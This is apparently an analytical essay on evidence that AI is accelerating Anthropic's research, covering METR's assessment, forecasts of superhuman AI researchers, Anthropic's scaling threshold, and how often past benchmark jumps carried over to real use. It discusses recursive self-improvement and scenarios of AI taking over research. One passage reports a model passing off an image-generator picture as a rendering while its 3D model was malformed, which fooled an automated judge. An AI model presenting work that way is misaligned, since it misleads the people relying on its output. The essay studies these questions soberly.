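Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in finding flaws may be its ability to tell real ones from false alarms. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, another partner, reported few false alarms, and so did curl's maintainers, although they had four. Suppose a maintainer has time to check 20 reports a week. If one report in ten is correct, the maintainer confirms two flaws, and if four in five are correct, 16. A model can therefore lead to many more repairs even if it finds no more flaws than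 its predecessors.

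## Anthropic's faster pace in 2026 and the forecasts it changed

In November 2026 METR published an assessment, based on internal data, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. Within days, several forecasters had moved up their dates for AI that could replace human researchers. In the months after its announcement, Mythos Preview had looked like a one-off shift, because the Opus models that followed were still on Anthropic's old trend. But Anthropic was also building models that it didn't release.

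### Adding the unreleased models

Later models can show whether a jump was a one-off shift or the start of a faster pace. The table shows how far above the old trend line Anthropic's best model would later be in each case, starting from Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 AECI points over that line, which rises 13.6 points a year.

| Months after Mythos Preview | One-off shift | Pace doubles from then on |
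|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 9.2 points |
| 6 | 5.8 points | 12.6 points |

The early evidence from inside the company was mixed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic described Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considered Model 2 somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model, but only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or a little over a month of progress at the old rate. He suspects that the index underrated Model 2 because Anthropic had built it for research rather than general use.

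Model 2 did better on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had removed the problems that model solved reliably.

Later internal models made a lasting change in pace more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly building better AI.) Adding the newest of the internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

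The rise in Anthropic's ratio matters more than its value of 1.9, because a single jump can produce a high ratio. Suppose Anthropic's models were spread evenly over a year and improved at the old pace, except for one jump of 5.8 points halfway through. A straight line fitted to them would rise by 22.3 points a year, 1.6 times the old rate. As more models arrived at the old pace, the ratio would fall back towards one. Anthropic's ratio rose instead, though a second one-off jump would also have raised it for a while.

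### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

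They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
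| AECI growth under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty within one analysis. The choice of analysis adds more, partly because the result depends on the old rate. A speedup of 1.1 times would mean almost no acceleration. If Anthropic's models now gain 26 points a year, the speedup is 1.9 times against an old rate of 13.6 points but 1.7 times against 15.7. Anthropic had published both old rates, for slightly different sets of models. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

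METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, so that part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the pooled figure less reliable. Anthropic could also have been catching up with its rivals, as some analysts argued about Mythos Preview.

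METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people, not AI, were responsible for the Mythos Preview jump, since human research could have started the faster pace and AI could now be sustaining it. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

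Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the information could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

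The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, so its independence matters. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

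The finding was at least awkward for Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that it came less than two months after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down. The finding also had an upside for Anthropic, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would welcome faster progress.

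### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Training computation is assumed to keep growing at its old rate. Better algorithms must then supply all of the extra progress, so they have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
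2. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important in finding better algorithms, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing. If only labour increases, twice the progress takes four times the labour, and three times the progress takes nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company that has kept up the doubled pace for several months is already working on harder problems, and its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate. The help from AI must therefore have grown beyond four to nine times just to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

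The first step depends on how much of past progress came from growing computation. If s is that share, then

speedup of algorithms = (overall speedup − s) ÷ (1 − s)

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between a third and a half. The table applies the same formula to other estimates of the overall pace, then squares the result, as in her second step. It omits the third step and assumes AI caused all of the speedup in each row.

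| Overall pace | Speedup of algorithms | Speedup of researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

Squaring greatly magnifies the uncertainty, so METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the overall pace becomes 1.3 to 23 times for labour. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important. If experiments were the tighter limit and labour's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speedup in algorithmic progress would need about 21 times the labour instead of six.

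A tenfold speedup is a bigger gain than a team ten times as large would provide, because people on a larger team have to coordinate and some of their work overlaps. Cotra compares the speedup to giving every researcher ten days of work time for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12-fold productivity would make progress 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's earlier estimate of how productivity translates into progress, but 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's more cautious estimate. METR's results are compatible with both rates.

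Cotra's larger worry is that the speedup will compound. Faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, and she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Whether this happens depends on whether better models speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Evidence on this point is among the most important, and Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

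### The AI Futures Project's revised dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the summer of 2026 its members expected this to happen later, but they changed their minds five days after METR published its assessment.

Their forecasts concern two milestones. A company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

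Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Assigning 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its own mathematical model. Even the most aggressive version, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November 2026. The speedup was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

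Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After the revision, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's assessment influenced them more than any other piece of evidence.

The group checked its new dates with several methods:

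| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that Anthropic's staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
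| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress can feed on itself | some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is the most persuasive of these, because it assumes only that the recent pace will continue, not that progress will keep accelerating. Someone who doubts Cotra's compounding could still arrive at a 2027 forecast this way, provided the recent pace is real and research taste keeps improving with it.

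The February 2027 date is harder to defend. The group's model simulates many futures with different settings, and fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Keeping only those selects for the fastest progress, and in most of them AI had matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later because progress in the remaining simulations had been accelerating less steeply.

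Filtering in this way also treats 1.7 as a measurement, though METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times. With 80% of that increase due to AI, the AI-driven speedup would be only about 1.2 times. In that case, part of the forecasters' surprise could come from an error in METR's estimate, and their forecast dates would have to move back again.

The other methods provide little independent confirmation. Most of them use data from the same company, and two depend partly or wholly on what its staff say about their productivity. Lifland and colleagues also looked for what their model had got wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion. Until they find out, it is hard to know how far to trust the model's dates after filtering.

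### Whether forecasters should have seen it coming

Mowshowitz changed his own expectations only slightly and was surprised that others changed theirs so much. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their internal results pointed to rapid progress. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He also cites Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thought a large revision was probably wise, but that it meant the earlier forecast had been a mistake.

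He has some evidence that this isn't hindsight. Anthropic's chart in the August Risk Report seemed to imply that AI was not substantially accelerating progress, and his review of the report had already called that hard to believe. Others had expected less acceleration, such as Greenblatt, who forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That forecast would have been right if the actual speedup was at the low end of what METR considers possible.

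Forecasters who already trusted the companies' statements had little reason to change their forecasts in November. But a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to describe its progress favourably, so those who had discounted Anthropic's statements could reasonably give more weight to an assessment by outsiders who had seen the data.

### Self-reports and well-specified tasks

METR had itself criticised Anthropic for relying on what employees said about their productivity. In its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey on using Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

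Even an honest and careful employee can easily overestimate the effect. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The same work now takes 56% of the time it used to, so she is 1.8 times as fast overall. If she spends the saved time on small analyses she would once have skipped, her output rises much further, but most of the extra work has little value.

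Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar point about low-value tasks. It proposes asking employees who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. It also says that a speedup much larger than its author expected would substantially shorten the author's timelines. The 12-fold figure should therefore not be ignored, but it isn't enough to support a forecast by itself.

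Benchmark scores avoid the problem of self-reports but have a narrower scope. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and much research lacks a clear goal or a result that someone can check. A model may be excellent at fixing a crashed training program but poor at deciding which of five ideas deserves a month of computing time. METR considers the link between benchmark scores and wider real-world ability uncertain. Reasoning models improved most at mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, so an acceleration on checkable tasks could overstate how close AI is to replacing researchers.

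### A warning threshold and a low risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

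In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached this point. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, and was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the same Risk Report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

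By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

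These judgements are compatible because Anthropic set the threshold well below the point at which it expects catastrophe. According to the August report, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company mainly fears that AI research will accelerate itself until effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, doubling the pace would mean hundredfold growth. Thousandfold growth would take three times the normal pace, and ten-billionfold growth would take ten times.

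The July models also still needed human researchers. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85% on CoBench, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. But AI can speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and METR had objected that the February report overlooked this danger. Even a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can help build a dangerous successor sooner.

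The threshold also matters because Anthropic plans to have certain safety work in place by the time its models reach it. By then, it intends to have done ambitious research on protecting itself from the best-resourced attackers, and to have improved its alignment assessments and its testing of safeguards. It also plans to be logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems. Mowshowitz judged in his review that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of this. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic was already behind its own schedule, even though those models themselves posed little risk of catastrophe.

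## How often the gains carried over to real-world use

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast applies to well-specified tasks, so its importance depends on how much gains on such tasks carry over to ordinary work. Past jumps give a rough idea of this, as some changed daily practice within weeks and others had no effect outside the test.

Carry-over has three grades. The lowest, new tests, means the gain also appears on fresh examples of the same task that the developers could not have tuned their system to. The middle grade, practical use, means people rely on the system or a close successor for regular work in the field the test came from. The highest, other fields, means people rely on it for a different kind of work.

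Deciding what counts as another field or as practical use takes some judgement. Chaff's hardest tests came from chip design, so software testing counts as another field. CPLEX's test models already came from many industries, so a new customer in forestry doesn't count as another field. Sales alone don't count as practical use, so Watson for Oncology doesn't qualify on the basis of its hospital contracts.

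### AlexNet after the contest

AlexNet kept most of its lead over earlier methods when tested on new photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. AlexNet's first guess was correct for 56.5% of the old photographs, compared with 35.1% for a typical method from before 2012. On the new photographs, the scores fell to 44.0% and 24.1%, so AlexNet's lead shrank only slightly, from 21.4 points to 19.9. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found that a statistical bias in how Recht's group had selected the new photographs explained most of the drop in scores.

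Leading image-recognition networks did much worse when household objects were photographed at odd angles and in unexpected rooms. They scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet, a collection of such photographs, than on ImageNet.

By May 2013, about seven months after the contest, Google was using similar networks to let people search their own unlabelled photographs. Google reported that these networks had roughly twice the precision of the other methods it had tried.

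The gains took longer to reach medicine. Networks of this kind learned to recognise diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for the disease without a specialist. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, it detected 87% of the cases that were more than mild and correctly cleared 90% of the other patients.

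Clinics could still lose much of the benefit. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a similar program in 11 Thai clinics and found that 21% of the first 1,838 photographs were not good enough for it to grade. Few clinics could darken a room for the photographs, and slow internet kept patients waiting.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers had long used statistical models called Gaussian mixtures to match short slices of sound to units of speech. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced these models with a deep neural network, which cut errors on a benchmark of telephone conversations by about a third. The older method needed more than six times as much training data to reach a similar error rate.

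Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups compared the two methods on several kinds of speech in 2012.

| Test | Word errors, older method | Word errors, neural network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (benchmark) | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |

The gain carried over to Google's own recordings but was smaller there. For voice input, this was partly because Google's older recogniser had trained on far more speech than the one in the benchmark, so it was harder to beat.

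Google put a neural speech recogniser into Android's voice input in mid-2012, about a year after Microsoft's result. Users pressed the same button as before and got fewer errors. But when Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognisers in 2020, they found an average error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-post rental company, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, roughly the average number of stars by which a prediction missed. Teams could see their results on one set of hidden ratings, but Netflix used a separate set to award the prize.

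According to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, teams improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months. The last 1.5 percentage points took another 16 months. In July 2009, a team that had combined many models won with an improvement of 10.06%, lowering the error from 0.9525 to 0.8567. Its error on the ratings whose results teams could see was 0.8554, so it had gained almost nothing by tuning to them.

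Netflix never used the winning system. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also begun streaming films, which gave it records of what people watched and made star ratings less important.

Netflix did deploy two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest, after its engineers reworked them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to incorporate new ratings. A blend of the two had an error of 0.88, 7.6% below Cinematch's. That was about three quarters of the winning entry's improvement, and the rest was too complicated to be worth implementing.

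### Thirteen jumps compared

The table puts these three cases alongside ten others. The delay is the time between the result and the first practical use.

| Jump | Size | Highest grade | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 6.5, 1998 | about 4 years | practical use | none for customers who upgraded |
| Chaff, 2001 | about 5 years | other fields | short for chip design, a few years for software testing |
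| Netflix Prize winner, 2009 | no earlier trend | new tests | never used |
| IBM Watson, 2011 | unknown | new tests | no proven use |
| Neural speech recognition, 2011 | a third fewer errors | practical use | about 1 year |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 6 years | other fields | 7 months for photo search, over 5 years for clinics |
| AlphaGo to AlphaZero, 2015–2017 | 5 to 10 years | other fields | under 2 years for Go players, about 4 more for video and sorting |
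| Stockfish's neural network, 2020 | just under 2 years | practical use | weeks |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | several years | practical use | 8 months |
| AI weather forecasts, 2022 | not estimated | practical use | just over 2 years |
| GNoME, 2023 | disputed | new tests | none known after 3 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months at first | practical use | none, released as products |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | about 5 months | practical use | none for selected partners |

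Ten of the 13 jumps reached practical use, all within about two and a half years. Larger jumps did not clearly carry over better, since Stockfish's modest gain spread faster than AlphaFold's. Only three reached other fields, usually after several more years and a substantial redesign.

Thirteen cases can't establish a rate with any precision. If k of n cases succeeded, a simple estimate of the chance that the next one will is

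estimate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The same assumption gives the intervals in the table.

| Grade reached or exceeded | Cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests | 13 of 13 | 93% | 77% to nearly 100% |
| Practical use | 10 of 13 | 73% | 49% to 92% |
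| Other fields | 3 of 13 | 27% | 8% to 51% |

The chance that a capability jump carries over to practical use could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 75 cases. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume the cases are independent, and AlphaGo was partly built on the kind of network that AlexNet had made popular.

Some grades are debatable, and changing them would also change the results. If the Netflix case were graded on the whole contest instead of the winning system, 11 of 13 jumps would have reached practical use and the estimate would rise to 80%. AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models could arguably count as having reached other fields, which would bring that count to five of 13 and the estimate to 40%, with an interval from 18% to 65%. Chaff is a doubtful success on new tests because it did no better than its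 predecessor GRASP on a broader set of formulas.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

The larger problem is that people are more likely to remember jumps that led to practical use. Suppose 100 systems made a jump and 30 reached practical use. If people remember 80% of the useful ones and 10% of the rest, they will remember 24 successes and seven failures, and will conclude that 77% of jumps carry over. Ten of the 13 cases above carried over, which is also 77%, so they are compatible with a true rate of 30%.

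Some failures, such as Watson's, are also famous, but usually because a company had spent heavily on the project or publicized it widely. Nobody writes the history of a new method that set a record in 2014 and then disappeared.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often benchmark jumps held up elsewhere. Two reviews cover parts of the question without relying on famous cases. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle, comparing the rankings visible to contestants with final rankings on fresh data. They found little sign that contestants had overfitted to the visible scores. This supports the high figure for new tests, at least when the new examples come from the same source.

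The evidence on practical use is much less favourable. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed programs that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest scans, many with excellent reported accuracy. Of the 62 studies that passed a quality screen, none described a program fit for clinical use. Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next program is fit for clinical use below 2%. That is far too low for a well-tested, record-breaking program, because researchers wrote most of these papers in a hurry with poor data, and few of the programs were jumps. But the review does show how much a count can change when it includes forgotten work.

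### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests language models on work that clients paid freelancers to do, such as product designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where they rate the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

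Measured by the odds of success, progress on the RLI was rapid and fairly steady, with no jump. The odds rose about 28% a month over the first eight months and 30% a month over the next five. Monthly gains in percentage points rose from under two to about five, but scores like these tend to follow an S-curve, which is steeper in the middle than near zero.

Better models explain only part of the rise. For the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave each model better tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. A client who hires an AI agent can use the same setup, so the scores are still a fair guide to what is possible.

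The RLI also shows why METR's time horizon may not transfer to other work. The measure depends on AI doing worse at tasks that take people longer. On the RLI, models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken freelancers longer. They finished some work in minutes that had taken people hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

This work is difficult to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but the judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from a 3D model. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice.

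Freelance projects come with a written brief and all the files, which ordinary jobs often lack. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Writing software and releasing it

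Language models have improved most at programming, and people use them most heavily for it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

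| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every stage, and Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25. If both matter equally at one stage, that implies

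output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

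The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which can be useful without being in an app store. The figure for releases also partly reflects how the tools work. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for the most independent agents, because those agents cannot release software themselves. The paper dates from May 2026, so it provides little evidence about models released later that year.

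Experiments should give a clearer answer, but METR has found them increasingly difficult to run. In early 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that experienced programmers had chosen, and found that AI made them 19% slower. METR (2026) reports a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first experiment were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

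METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks take ten hours each with or without AI, while the other half take ten hours each without it and one hour with it. AI then saves 45% of the total time. If the programmer holds back the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show no time savings.

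Surveys of real-world gains depend on people's impressions. When METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of the seven and was confident that both had exaggerated.

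### Mathematics and other discoveries

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of test gains carrying over to real work. In mid-2025, AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Within about a year, they were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

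That count starts from a list of problems rather than successes, so it avoids much of the bias towards famous results. The same precaution matters for the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, which is extraordinary but a much lower rate than the 372 papers alone would suggest.

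Solving open problems is a mathematician's work, so this gain was useful in practice as soon as the proofs were correct. Other fields have yet to benefit. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he was sure that some of the ideas would eventually have practical value once people understood them.

METR's *Q* (2026) examines whether AI has raised the overall rate of discovery in several areas, and finds large differences between them. Reports of security flaws have risen sharply. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But seven series on optimisation showed no clear acceleration. The chess engine Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and four yearly releases made the solver Gurobi only 1.4 times as fast in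 total.

METR finds this puzzling because AI systems have set individual records in optimisation. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on optimisation, or that AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret.

### Features that predict carry-over

In these cases, the best predictor of whether gains carried over to real-world use was how closely the test resembled that use. CPLEX and the weather programs had realistic tests, but Watson did not. AlphaFold's gains carried over more to structural biology than to drug development, and its contest closely resembled only the work of structural biologists.

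How easily a improvement fits into existing work mainly affects how fast it reaches users, and an easy fit helped Stockfish, CPLEX and Android's voice input reach them quickly. The Netflix contest's test was realistic enough when the contest began, but the winning system would have taken so much engineering to deploy that its small gain wasn't worth it.

Easy checking helped developers train reasoning models, and it lets users discard bad answers with little effort, as they can with a computer-checked proof. But easy checking is not enough by itself. Stockfish's developers can test any change by having the engine play thousands of games, yet AI has not sped up the engine's progress. Easy checking is not strictly necessary either, since scores on the RLI, which needs human judges, have risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

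A slower later step, such as human review for software or clinical trials for drugs, limits the benefit even when everything else is favourable. These four features come from cases whose outcomes were already known. Only three of the 13 jumps were clear failures, so many other explanations would fit equally well.

Harmful uses also involve slower steps. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of published security flaws was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited was 10% higher. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so the number of exploited flaws may still catch up.

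## How one benchmark jump should change an estimate of AI risk

A benchmark jump is only indirect evidence about risk. Most past jumps reached practical use, but few spread to other fields, and harmful uses face obstacles of their own. Still, a jump can be a sign that AI is advancing faster than expected, and forecasters need a way to decide how much to change their estimates.

The standard way is Bayes' rule. A forecaster lists the possible explanations, gives each a probability, and asks how likely the new observation would be if that explanation were true. Then

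new probability = (old probability × chance of the observation) ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all the explanations. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a forecaster is estimating the risk of a specific catastrophe by a set date. The forecaster considers three possibilities: the old trend continues, the new model brings a one-off shift, or the pace of progress has permanently increased. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

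| | Old trend | One-off shift | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the release | 80% | 12% | 8% |
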